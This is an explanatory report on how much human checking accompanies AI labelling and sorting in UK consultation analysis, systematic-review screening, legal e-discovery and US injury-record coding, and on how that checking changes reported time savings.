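None of the three evaluations timed people labelling the same answers without Consult, so the time saved can't be given as a percentage. Some of the Scottish reviewers were sure Consult had helped, and one said it had "saved us a heck of a lot of time".

The November 2024 test gives a rough idea of how fast people label answers without AI. DSIT says the work took people six hours and Consult three minutes. Labelling took people 36 seconds per answer if each adviser spent six hours on 600 answers, or 18 seconds if six hours was the two advisers' combined time.

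If doing the work by hand takes 36 seconds per answer, checking every answer for 28 seconds, the estimated mean in the work and pensions evaluation, would save 22% of the time. If it takes 18 seconds, checking would take longer than doing the work by hand. These comparisons are unreliable because the consultations were different and the advisers also had to judge whether each answer was relevant and whether it supported the proposal. But they give no reason to expect a large saving when people check everything.

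Checking only a sample saves much more time. Labelling 50,000 water answers by hand would take 500 hours at the slower speed or 250 at the faster one. The experts spent 22 hours checking, so the saving would be 91% to 96%, nearly all of it from leaving most of the labels unchecked. This doesn't count the time spent signing off themes or reading long submissions.

Some published time savings probably include almost no checking. The housing ministry (MHCLG) reports in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) that a pilot of another tool, PlanAI, cut the time needed to analyse responses to a planning consultation from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. In 16 minutes, a person could check 48 answers at 20 seconds each.

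The Incubator for AI estimates a smaller saving for Extract, its tool for turning planning documents into digital records rather than sorting them. It says users have to review and correct the results, and that Extract cuts the total time by an estimated half or so.

### The claim of 75,000 days and £20 million

The government's best-known figure for Consult comes from DSIT's May 2025 press release, *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. The release said the tool could help save officials from around 75,000 days of analysis across 500 consultations a year, which costs £20 million in staff time. That is an average of about 150 days and £40,000 per consultation.

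The £20 million seems to be the current cost of the analysis rather than the net saving after checking. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes it as the estimated amount spent on the process, which Consult could "significantly reduce". Officials could save all of it only if they spent no time signing off themes, checking labels or reading answers. In the work and pensions evaluation, checking alone took at least 75 working days, half the time given for an entire consultation in DSIT's figures, though this consultation was much larger than average.

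The total of 75,000 days is plausible. An earlier Incubator for AI page, which Sobieski quoted in an email in February 2025, said that 30,000 responses took about 25 analysts three months, including writing the report. That is roughly 1,600 working days, so fewer than 50 consultations of this size would account for the total. The number of consultations is less certain, as the government has given it as about 500, about 600, and between 700 and 800.

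The Department for Transport estimates that its own tool saves 50% to 70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which would be £10 million to £14 million on a £20 million bill. It also expects to save £1.5 million to £4 million a year across its roughly 55 consultations. At that rate, the saving across 500 consultations would be £14 million to £36 million, so savings of around £20 million are possible if other departments' consultations are as expensive. But the department doesn't require anyone to check the AI's labels. If officials checked every label and saved only 22%, the saving on a £20 million bill would be about £4 million, even if labelling accounted for the whole bill.

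### How much officials plan to check

DSIT promised when it announced the Scottish results that officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses, using a dashboard with filters and a search function. The promise included no minimum number of responses to check, so an official could keep it by opening a few under each theme.

DSIT checked much more in its next consultation, on helping people who lack internet access or digital skills. According to DSIT's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025), people read all 800 responses in full and combined the AI's output with extensive manual review. The Incubator for AI found that its software had helped the team identify the main themes faster, but that the team still had to read everything to write the report. Reading everything is much easier with 800 responses than with 50,000. These responses may also have deserved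 more attention, since most of those sent through the online form came from organisations.

The Department for Transport took the opposite approach and made checking the labels optional for its tool, which had sorted 200,000 responses by the time of its evaluation. It concluded that people should spend their time on the themes and on writing up the results. Officials read a random sample of responses to see whether the AI has missed a main theme, using a calculator to work out how many they need for about 95% confidence. A theme that appears in 3% of responses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 100. This small amount of reading is worthwhile because one missing theme can affect thousands of labels. In live use, the AI found 90% of the themes on the final list, and people added the rest.

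Leaving most labels unchecked may also be a legal problem. DSIT acknowledges concerns about how to use AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". Officials can check a sample to confirm that the ranking of themes is about right, but this doesn't prove that an official considered a particular person's objection.

The Incubator for AI and the innovation charity Nesta asked 144 people about Consult in 18 group sessions. Most thought human oversight was crucial, and Nesta reports that they suggested more checking for sensitive and local issues. The benefits consultation got far more checking than the water review, but it was also an evaluation designed to produce a lot of data, so the difference may have little to do with how sensitive the subject was.

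The Incubator for AI is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and isn't taking new ones. The UK government's *Consult* (2026), a notice from July 2026, invites departments to join a waiting list before a full rollout planned for 2027. Neither page sets a minimum share of answers that people must check.

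## Screening studies for systematic reviews

A single sorting error can matter more in a systematic review than in a ministry's consultation, because one missed study can change the review's conclusion. Systematic reviews gather all the research on a question, such as whether a drug works, and doctors and health agencies base decisions on them. A database search for a review often returns thousands of records. Researchers first screen these by reading each title and abstract and discarding whatever clearly doesn't fit, then read the remaining papers in full.

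Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, repeated the searches behind 23 reviews published by Cochrane, which is known for its strict reviews of health research. The search for a review about giving fluids to people in palliative care returned 5,043 records. Only four belonged in the review, so a team that missed one would have lost a quarter of its evidence.

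Sanghera and colleagues put the top screening speed at about two abstracts a minute, so the palliative care search would take the usual two readers a combined 84 hours. The second reader is there because people miss relevant studies. One person screening alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding one, according to research cited in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The three people who screened a test set of 800 records for Sanghera and colleagues missed more, between 22.5% and 28% of the studies that the original teams had included. But the original teams had also read the full papers, and some of those studies may not have looked relevant from the abstract.

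### How researchers calculate workload reduction

Most researchers who study AI screening don't time anybody, and instead compare the AI's decisions with those people made in a finished review. They usually report recall and a "workload reduction", which Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, define as

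workload reduction = (all records − records the AI keeps) ÷ all records

For a review about preventing hernias, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 117 of 3,937 records, a workload reduction of 97%. That figure includes every discarded record as work saved, which is correct only if nobody checks the discarded records.

It also rises when the AI discards relevant studies, so an AI that threw out all 3,937 records would score 100%. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) counts only the records that the AI was right to discard, but this makes little difference because only 18 of the hernia records were relevant. The AI that threw out everything would still score 99.5%, so either figure is nearly meaningless without the recall.

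### What the simulations found

Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested GPT-4o on a living review, which is updated as new studies appear. The review covered drugs that act on dopamine as a treatment for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that often comes with depression. The team refined their prompts on 1,045 records, then tested the prompts on the other 11,939 from the original search and on two later updates.

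GPT-4o would have reduced the number of records people had to screen by 66% in the original search, 79% in the first update and 86% in the second. It kept all 63 studies that ended up in the review. It discarded 30 others that people had read in full and then rejected, so using it would also have saved them that reading.

The updates are weak evidence about recall, because they contained only three of the 63 studies. An AI that finds 80% of relevant studies would find all three about half the time.

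Homiar and colleagues also left out the time they spent writing and testing the instructions, which was spread over three months. At two abstracts a minute, the AI would have saved each reader about 74 hours on the original search, but only three and a half hours on the two updates combined. A team that has already screened its original search by hand might need many updates to recover the time it spent setting up the AI.

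Looareesuwan and colleagues tested three models on five reviews, after adjusting the instructions for each review with just five example studies. The first two columns of figures below show their total results across all five reviews.

| Model | Kept, of 10,819 records | Missed, of 181 relevant studies | Recall by review | Workload reduction by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 824 | 2 | 90–100% | 65–97% |
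| Llama 3.1 | 1,026 | 5 | 90–100% | 62–97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 377 | 33 | 77–89% | 76–99% |

Qwen looks best on workload, but its advantage is small. It kept 447 fewer records than Gemini, which would save two readers about seven and a half hours in total, but it missed 31 more studies, or one for every 14 minutes saved. By Lijo's break-even rule, Qwen is the better choice only if missing a study does less harm than spending 14 more minutes on screening.

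Perfect recall in a single review can also be partly luck. Gemini found all 18 relevant studies in the hernia review, but Looareesuwan and colleagues give a confidence interval of 77% to 100% for its recall. They also tested the models on full papers, where recall ranged from 67% to 100%. Before that test, they put back the relevant studies that each model had missed in the abstracts, so the result doesn't show how many relevant studies would pass both stages. They want to use the AI to support a second reviewer, not to run the whole process.

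A team can't easily predict how well a model will screen records for its review. Sciurti and colleagues had a small version of Llama rate records from 0 to 100 and kept those that scored at least 75. This method correctly rejected more than 90% of the irrelevant records in a review of vitamins for COVID-19, but only about 13% in a review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In the 23 Cochrane reviews, recall ranged from 76% to 100% depending on the model and the instructions. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would probably miss fewer studies.

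Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of AI in literature reviews for *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, a 2025 conference abstract from a medical consultancy. The median workload reduction was 65%, based on 25 figures. The median time saving was 60%, based on only eight figures. The median time saved per study was about one minute, based on 31 figures.

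### Checking in a published review

Few teams report using this kind of AI. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 2,271 articles from 2017 to 2024, in which about 5% reported using machine learning, mostly for screening. Some teams may have used it without saying so.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) describes a real review in which people checked only some of the AI's screening decisions. Two Llama models screened the same 1,888 records, and each gave a decision, the evidence for it and a confidence score. People decided the cases where the models disagreed, where a model flagged uncertainty, or where its confidence was below 80%. Screening excluded 1,498 records and sent 390 on to full reading, and the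 review included 32 studies.

The account of the screening doesn't say how many records people read, so we can't calculate the share of records checked or the time saved. The checking also depended on scores that the models produced when asked, without any statistical calculation. If both models confidently made the same mistake, the rules didn't require anyone to look at the record.

To measure the models' accuracy, people labelled 150 records and found 80 relevant. One model found 54 of these (67.5%) and the other found 64 (80%). The combined process should have done better, because people checked the records on which the models disagreed. If the models made their mistakes independently, both would have missed about five of the 80, but if they tended to miss the same abstracts, both could have missed as many as 16. Wang, Qasem and colleagues tested each model separately and didn't report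 the recall of the two models and the human checkers together.

The test also raises a larger doubt, because 53% of the 150 records in its sample were labelled relevant, but only 21% of all 1,888 records passed the screening. If the sample was random, as Wang, Qasem and colleagues report, around 1,000 of the 1,888 records were relevant and the screening lost more than 600 of them. Alternatively, the sample may have been unrepresentative, or the people who labelled it may have applied the criteria more loosely. An elusion test, which checks a sample of the discarded records, would have helped to settle this.

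Teams that used the AI tool LitQuest only to rank records still read nearly half of them on average. Cochrane plans to support more of its reviews with its Evidence Pipeline, a service in which a crowd of people checks automated results.

### Timed comparisons

In the largest timed comparison, people saved far less time than the simulations suggest. Wang, Cao and colleagues trained a model called LEADS on thousands of medical reviews and tested it with 15 clinicians (*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, 2025). Each clinician chose ten of 30 abstracts for each of ten review topics. For half the topics, they saw LEADS's ranking and its reasons. In a separate test, two medical researchers extracted data from published trials with and without LEADS.

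Some of the same researchers had earlier run a smaller trial of a system called TrialMind, described in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*. Two people each chose ten abstracts from sets of 100, and the AI had ranked half of the sets.

A third comparison, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), recorded the hours two junior researchers each spent on a whole review. Both worked at the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, and in early 2024 each reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects growth. One used no AI, and the other used tools including ChatGPT and Claude.

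Two more studies timed data extraction, in which people copy facts such as the number of patients from a paper into a form. As with sorting, people have to compare the AI's answers with a document. Ishikane and colleagues ran a randomised trial with five reviewers, who filled in forms about papers on mpox. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* compared manual extraction with extraction by a customised chatbot followed by human review.

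| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Choose 10 of 30 abstracts | 580 seconds | 449 seconds | 23% |
| TrialMind trial | Choose 10 of 100 abstracts | not given | not given | 44% |
| Egan and colleagues | Find and select papers | 33 hours | 30 hours | 9% |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Extract data | 114 seconds | 83 seconds | 27% |
| Ishikane and colleagues | Summarise and assess a paper | 34.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 20% |
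| Customised chatbot study | Extract data | about 36 minutes | under 14 minutes | about 61% |

(Wang, Cao and colleagues report the first saving as 20.8%, but their times give 22.6%.)

The clinicians spent about 15 seconds per abstract with LEADS and 19 without it, and their recall was slightly higher with it (81% versus 78%). They said the AI was most useful for quickly sorting abstracts that were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, while those in between still needed a closer look. The task was much easier than real screening, because the clinicians had to choose a third of the abstracts, whereas a real team might be looking for a few studies among thousands. Some of the authors work for an AI company.

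The larger saving with TrialMind may be due to the longer lists. When an AI has ranked 100 abstracts, people can read from the top and skim or skip the rest. With only two participants, the larger saving could also be due to chance.

In the comparison by Egan and colleagues, the researcher with AI spent less time searching (16 hours instead of 23) but more time deciding which papers to include (14 hours instead of 10). Egan and colleagues explain that the researcher without AI got to know the papers while searching, which made selection quicker. The AI summaries therefore postponed some of the reading instead of removing it. The final lists of 20 and 22 papers had only four in common, but two researchers without AI might also have chosen different papers.

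The rest of that comparison involved AI-written text and shows how corrections can reduce the time saved. The AI-assisted researcher reached the first draft 36% faster. But government officials judged that draft weaker, and revising it took 27 hours instead of about 18, so the final saving was 23%.

The customised chatbot extracted the data from a paper in 26.6 seconds, about 99% less time than a person took. With human review included, the saving was about 61%, and nearly all the remaining time was spent on that review.

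Ishikane and colleagues found a smaller saving, perhaps because the AI only summarised the paper and the reviewers still had to assess it and propose what doctors should do. The study timed only 20 tasks, so the difference in speed could be due to chance. Every extracted answer was correct with or without the AI.

None of these experiments timed people checking thousands of discarded abstracts. The extraction results can't substitute for that measurement, because finding wrongly discarded studies requires going through all the discarded abstracts, whereas someone checking an extracted number knows which paper to open.

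### What the guidance asks for

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish reviews, issued a joint position on AI, written by Flemyng and colleagues. Review authors may use AI under human oversight if they can show that it won't make the review less rigorous. They remain responsible for the results, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including decisions about which studies to include, and describe any steps they took to verify its output.

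The joint position sets no minimum share of documents that people must check. Under it, review authors should consider who will use the review, for what purpose, and how much risk of error is tolerable. A team could therefore justify more checking for a review that will guide treatment than for a quick overview. In a 2026 talk, Flemyng likewise advised reviewers to judge an AI's performance by the potential impact of its errors and the degree of human oversight.

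Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which use shortcuts to produce results sooner, is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) tell authors not to automate any step fully and to have a person verify all AI outputs. A decision to discard an abstract is an AI output, so following this literally would require someone to read every discarded abstract, which would eliminate most of the workload reduction in the simulations.

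Gartlehner and colleagues mainly recommend AI as an extra check on people. One person often screens alone in a rapid review, and an AI could recheck the abstracts that person excluded and flag possible mistakes. If the person misses 13% of relevant studies and the AI independently misses 10%, the two together would miss only 1.3%. The real figure would probably be higher, because both are likely to misjudge the same vague abstracts. This check makes the review better but slightly slower, since somebody has to look at the abstracts the AI flags.

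### Trust in unchecked results

Requiring a person to approve the AI's work doesn't guarantee that they look at it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) studied attitudes to checking using CoSLR, a system that helps researchers with reviews from the first question to the final report. At CoSLR's checkpoints, a person must approve the search, choose the papers and accept the report before the work can continue, but they can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation.

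After using CoSLR for about 15 minutes each, 63 people rated from one to five how much they trusted its generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02, and 35% chose four or five. These ratings apply to AI-written text, not sorting. About 70% of the people also wanted more opportunities to step in by hand, at stages such as screening.

People who trusted the unchecked output more also tended to expect larger time savings, though the link was fairly weak (a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match). They may expect to save time by not checking, or they may be more enthusiastic about AI in general. Islam and colleagues measured neither the time people took nor whether they checked anything, so their data can't separate these explanations. No participant completed a full review, and the question about expected savings had no option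 for "none". Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the mandatory checkpoints.

Islam and colleagues suggest requiring people to do more at the checkpoints where mistakes matter most. For example, users might have to open a cited source before accepting a decision about which papers to include. This would make it harder to approve results without looking, but it would also use some of the time users expect to save.

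### What checking does to an 80% saving

Suppose a team has 10,000 abstracts and an AI discards 8,000 of them, a workload reduction of 80%. Two people each read the remaining 2,000, at two abstracts a minute. Without the AI, they would each read all 10,000, which would take a combined 167 hours. Suppose also that 100 of the abstracts are relevant, and the AI keeps 90 of these and discards ten. A single reader overlooks 13% of relevant studies, while two readers together overlook almost none.

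| Who reads the 8,000 discarded abstracts | Total time | Time saved | Share of the 80% saving left | Relevant studies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33 hours | 80% | 100% | 10 |
| One person reads a sample of 500 | 38 hours | 78% | 97% | 9 or 10 |
| One person reads a sample of 3,600 | 63 hours | 62% | 78% | 6 |
| One person reads all of them | 100 hours | 40% | 50% | 1 |
| Two people read all of them | 167 hours | 0% | 0% | 0 |

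The percentages are the same at any reading speed, as long as people read the discarded abstracts as fast as the others. They don't include the time spent setting up the AI. If the two readers first had to screen 1,045 records to refine the instructions, as in the anhedonia review, and the AI then discarded 80% of the rest, the saving with no further checking would fall from 80% to 72%.

Reading the sample of 500 takes little time but reveals very little. Only about one in every 800 discarded abstracts is relevant, so more than half of such samples would contain none. If the reader found none, the team could be 95% confident only that the pile held fewer than about 48 relevant studies, and the AI's recall could still be as low as 65%. A small sample can be enough for a consultation, but a review team needs to find nearly every relevant study.

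To rule out five or more lost studies with the same confidence, one person would have to read about 3,600 discarded abstracts without finding or overlooking a relevant one. In this example they would probably find about four relevant abstracts, which would show that the AI had missed too many. The team would then have to improve the instructions or read the rest of the pile.

When one person reads the whole discarded pile, the AI in effect replaces the second reader for those abstracts. The team keeps half of the headline saving and recovers most of the lost studies, and a person has looked at every AI decision. The estimate of one lost study may be too optimistic, though, because the abstracts the AI misjudged may be harder than average and people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

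The same check saves no time for a team that had only one reader to begin with, because reading both piles takes that person 83 hours, as long as reading all 10,000 abstracts without the AI. The team could save time only if the AI's reasons helped the reader go faster. If they cut the reading time by 23%, as for the clinicians who used LEADS, the team would save about 19 hours.

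## Legal document review and routine coding

Cochrane and its partners let each review team decide how much of the AI's work to check. In legal discovery, and in agencies that code records in bulk, a rule usually sets the amount. Lawyers follow a protocol the two sides have negotiated, and coders work on the records the software sends them.

### How technology-assisted review works

A large company may have millions of documents to search when it is sued, so lawyers have used technology-assisted review for more than a decade. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional process. Attorneys label a set of documents as relevant or not, software learns from their labels and ranks the rest, and people read the highest-ranked ones. In a variant called active learning, the software keeps learning from people's decisions as they read. Either way, people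 read most of the documents that are kept and hardly any of those that are discarded.

Generative AI doesn't need a labelled set. Lawyers write out what counts as relevant, and a language model applies those instructions to each document and explains its decision. This also lets lawyers skip the first human reading of the kept pile. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, a California antitrust case, LinkedIn chose a tool called Relativity aiR to make the final relevance decisions on 204,444 documents, with people checking only samples. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that the plaintiffs never objected to the AI making those decisions. The retired judge who first approved technology-assisted review, in 2012, considers the June 2026 order in the case the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role.

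### The elusion test

Lawyers estimate how many relevant documents they have missed by reading a random sample of the discarded documents. For example, lawyers who have found 20,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000 might read 2,400 of the discarded ones and find six that are relevant.

elusion rate = 6 / 2,400 = 0.25%

relevant documents missed = 0.25% × 900,000 = 2,250

recall = 20,000 / (20,000 + 2,250) = 90%

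The estimate is rough because the sample contained only six relevant documents. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a range for a small percentage, gives a 95% interval of 0.11% to 0.54%. The lawyers may have missed about 1,030 to 4,900 relevant documents, so recall could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Recall in that range would probably satisfy a court. Twigger writes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that lawyers have generally been able to defend recall of 70% to 80%.

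Clayton Utz's *AI implementation 03* gives a speed of 60 documents an hour for human reviewers. At that speed, the test sample takes 40 hours to read, and the whole discarded pile would take 15,000. The sample is 0.27% of the pile. The lawyers would need nearly the same sample for a pile of 100,000 documents, because its size depends mostly on the precision they want, so people check a smaller share of the documents in bigger cases.

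The parties to a lawsuit negotiate how precise the sampling must be. The law firm Sidley describes a 2024 case against OpenAI in which the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, while OpenAI proposed 95% and five points. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms require a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385.

### A test that reported perfect recall

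An elusion test can also be badly wrong, as the law firm Redgrave found when it compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one, a single lawyer worked with Relativity aiR, and in the other, 24 reviewers used active learning. The task was difficult because a relevant document had to contain evidence about whether someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not just mention opioids or sales.

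An expert then read 1,000 randomly chosen documents, without seeing either set of results, and marked 73 as relevant. Keeling's *Results Are In* compares the results with the expert's decisions.

| | One lawyer with generative AI | 24 reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 18 | 1,123 |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |

The team of 24 had also run its own elusion test, which put its recall at 100%. According to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, the test missed the problem because reviewers had read some relevant documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant. The standard test is designed to find relevant documents that the software has left unread, so it can't detect such mistakes. The software also learned from the wrong labels.

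The team hadn't rushed. It spent 1,123 hours, or 90 seconds for each of the 45,004 documents, and more per document read if it stopped before reading them all. Redgrave attributes the low recall to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general.

The remedy is to sample the documents people have rejected as well as the ones they never opened. ACEDS recommends sampling both groups, along with the documents people marked as relevant. Sidley quotes a court-appointed official in a patent case who defined the test to include documents that lawyers had read and judged irrelevant.

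Relativity's software manual, *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, recommends the broader of two tests, which draws its sample from all the documents. It says this test takes about as much effort as the narrower one near the end of a review, because people have already labelled many of the sampled documents. But if nobody rereads those documents, the test will count any mistakes in the original labels as correct answers.

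The expert's judgement was not perfect either. Redgrave showed the expert the AI's reasons for flagging 151 documents that the expert had marked as irrelevant, and the expert changed ten of the documents to relevant. Keeling counts these as documents the AI helped to find. Cameron points out that nobody independent judged whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded them. Redgrave also didn't test whether the AI's reasons could lead the expert to change a document from relevant to irrelevant.

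### What courts require

The main federal rules on discovery don't prescribe a sample size or a maximum elusion rate, so the checking depends largely on what the parties agree beforehand. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the terms agreed in James v. Cerebras Systems, a copyright case, and approved by a California judge in July 2026. A party that uses AI to decide what to hand over must disclose its instructions to the AI. It must also sample the discarded documents at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which means reading about 2,400 of them. If the elusion rate exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss how to fix the problem.

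Twigger regards both numbers as demanding. The sample is about six times as large as the more common five-point margin requires. But the 3% limit can be very lenient when relevant documents are rare. In the example with 900,000 discarded documents, an elusion rate of 3% would mean the lawyers had missed 27,000 relevant documents and found 20,000, for a recall of 43%. Redgrave's team of 24 had an elusion rate of about 3% and missed more than a third of the relevant documents. The Cerebras protocol also requires the parties to report recall, which would reveal such a failure if they measured it on the whole collection.

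The plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case asked for similar figures: elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the AI. The judge refused because the plaintiffs hadn't pointed to any specific gap in what LinkedIn had handed over (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) notes that the parties agreed their protocol in 2023, before they were thinking about AI review, and that it required them to disclose only that they were using technology-assisted review.

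This makes it hard for anyone outside a case to know how much lawyers check. A sample like the one in the Cerebras protocol would cover 1.2% of LinkedIn's 204,444 documents, but LinkedIn could choose a larger or smaller one. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the side that holds the documents can measure elusion, so the other side would have to find evidence of missing documents before it could see the figures for how many are missing.

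Other judges have allowed closer checking. Berman and colleagues report that two days after the LinkedIn order, a court in the same district told Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the documents its reviewers had marked as irrelevant when training the software. Such a sample lets an opponent look for the kind of mistake that Redgrave's reviewers made.

### Why privilege review gets more checking

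Some relevant documents are privileged, which means a party may withhold them because they contain confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Handing one over by accident can reveal the client's legal advice to the other side. Under the Cerebras order, accidental disclosure doesn't waive the privilege, but the opposing lawyers may still remember what they read.

Many lawyers therefore still have people read every document for privilege, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), even though software is now commonly used to judge relevance. Under the Cerebras protocol, lawyers may check the AI's relevance decisions by sampling, but a person has to confirm its decisions on privilege. In this respect privilege review resembles the sensitivity review of government archives, where people read everything.

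Here, importance affects checking regardless of how the reviewer feels. In the experiments on stakes, people had to notice that an error mattered and then choose to work harder. Under the protocol, reviewers receive the document whether or not they think it is important, but the protocol can't ensure that they read it carefully.

Lawyers do the extra checking partly because privilege is important and partly because they have more reason to doubt the result. Arnold & Porter says that technology-assisted review has been less effective at finding privileged documents than relevant ones. Whether an email is privileged can depend on who received it, because copying in an outsider may end the confidentiality.

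An Arnold & Porter attorney used an AI tool to review about 500,000 documents for privilege in an antitrust case. Another attorney spent almost two weeks setting it up, mostly working out which people and law firms in the documents were on the client's side. The tool sorted the documents into privileged, not privileged and several categories in between, such as emails to a lawyer that neither sought nor contained obvious legal advice. People checked samples of the clear categories, while the unclear ones needed a fuller reading. The first attorney made little use of the AI's written reasons but found the categories helpful for deciding what to check first.

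The process cost about 75% less than the estimate for having contract attorneys read everything. Arnold & Porter warns that the saving depends on how much people check, which depends on how much risk of accidental disclosure the client will accept.

### Hours and costs after checking

Clayton Utz, an Australian law firm, reports the same saving on relevance. Its review of 34,000 documents took a quarter of the usual time and money, including preparing the instructions and checking quality. Relativity, which sells the aiR tools, describes a London law firm that switched to AI partway through reading about 100,000 documents, after which people had to check only about 20,000. Relativity says the firm finished the first reading in one week instead of four and saved about £50,000.

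| Account | Documents | Human work | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold & Porter | about 500,000 | Two weeks of set-up, then checks by category | 75% of cost |
| Clayton Utz | 34,000 | Instructions and quality checks | 75% of cost and time |
| Relativity | about 100,000 | Checking about 20,000 documents | Three weeks and £50,000 |
| Keeling | 45,004 | 18 hours of one lawyer's time | 98% of hours |

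All four accounts come from the software's seller or from law firms that used it, and firms have little reason to publicise a review that went badly.

At Clayton Utz, the AI read the documents in five hours. People reading 60 an hour would need 567 hours, so the AI alone would save 99% of the time. If the firm's "one-quarter of the time" refers to working hours, the whole job took about 142 hours, nearly all spent on preparation and checking, which reduced the saving to 75%.

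Redgrave's 98% time saving would also shrink if lawyers read the documents the AI kept. With 7.3% of the collection relevant, recall of 88% and precision of 29%, the AI must have kept about 10,000 documents. Reading them at 60 an hour would take about 166 hours and reduce the saving to 84%. The reviewers using active learning kept only about 5,400 because their precision was higher, so rereading those documents would take roughly half as long.

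Most of these savings are measured against people reading every document, an easy baseline to beat. *More Accurate (Gen)AI Doesn’t Always Reduce Total Document Review Costs* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) summarises an analysis by Jeremy Pickens, of the legal services company Elevate, of a law firm's claim that generative AI had halved the cost of a review. Only about 3% of the documents were relevant. Older software might have found 90% of those, though only one in ten of the documents it flagged would have been relevant. Lawyers would then have read 27% of the collection, and Pickens puts the saving at almost 70% after other costs.

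The older software can cost less overall because it typically adds no charge per document. Pickens assumes generative AI costs ten cents per document, or $50,000 for a collection of 500,000, before any checking. But the AI's better precision leaves people fewer irrelevant documents to read, which saves more when a larger share of the collection is relevant. Pickens assumes an expert would spend 20 hours on either method, training the older software or writing the AI's instructions.

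### Injury records and the confidence threshold

Government coding offices have used another rule for years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 300,000 descriptions of workplace injuries a year, according to *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*. A typical one describes a nurse who strained their lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped. Each description needs up to six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the injury's main and secondary sources.

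Until 2014, people assigned every code in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury and illness data. Since then, software has assigned a code whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, and people have coded the rest, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. The bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* lists the share coded by software for each task.

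| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

Averaged over the six tasks, the human share was 15% in 2019, 34% in 2020, 8% in 2022 and 19% in 2023. With 300,000 descriptions and six codes each, even 15% comes to about 270,000 codes a year.

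The two increases had different causes. In 2020 the bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people, because the disease was new and there were so many cases, rather than relying on the software to flag the ones it couldn't code reliably. In 2023 the bureau adopted a new version of the injury codes, and some of the old training examples didn't convert cleanly, so the software assigned fewer codes automatically. An experiment lasting a few hours couldn't have revealed either change. An office that plans its staffing around the 8% in a good year will be short of coders when events like a new disease or a revision of the codes increase the manual work.

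In slides from 2019, the Bureau of Labor Statistics described how to choose the threshold. Staff try every threshold from 0 to 100%, use the software's code above it and a person's code below it, and compare the results with carefully checked codes. They pick the threshold that gives the best overall quality. The method allows for human error, much as Agarwal and colleagues did when they gave people only the statements on which people would do better than the AI. It doesn't account for people's time, so it might send a record to a person for a tiny gain in accuracy.

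Under this rule, people don't check codes above the threshold. The slides recommend holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the software, which is the only way to find out if it has started assigning wrong codes with high confidence. The bureau's public account gives the share of codes assigned automatically, but not their error rate or the hours saved.

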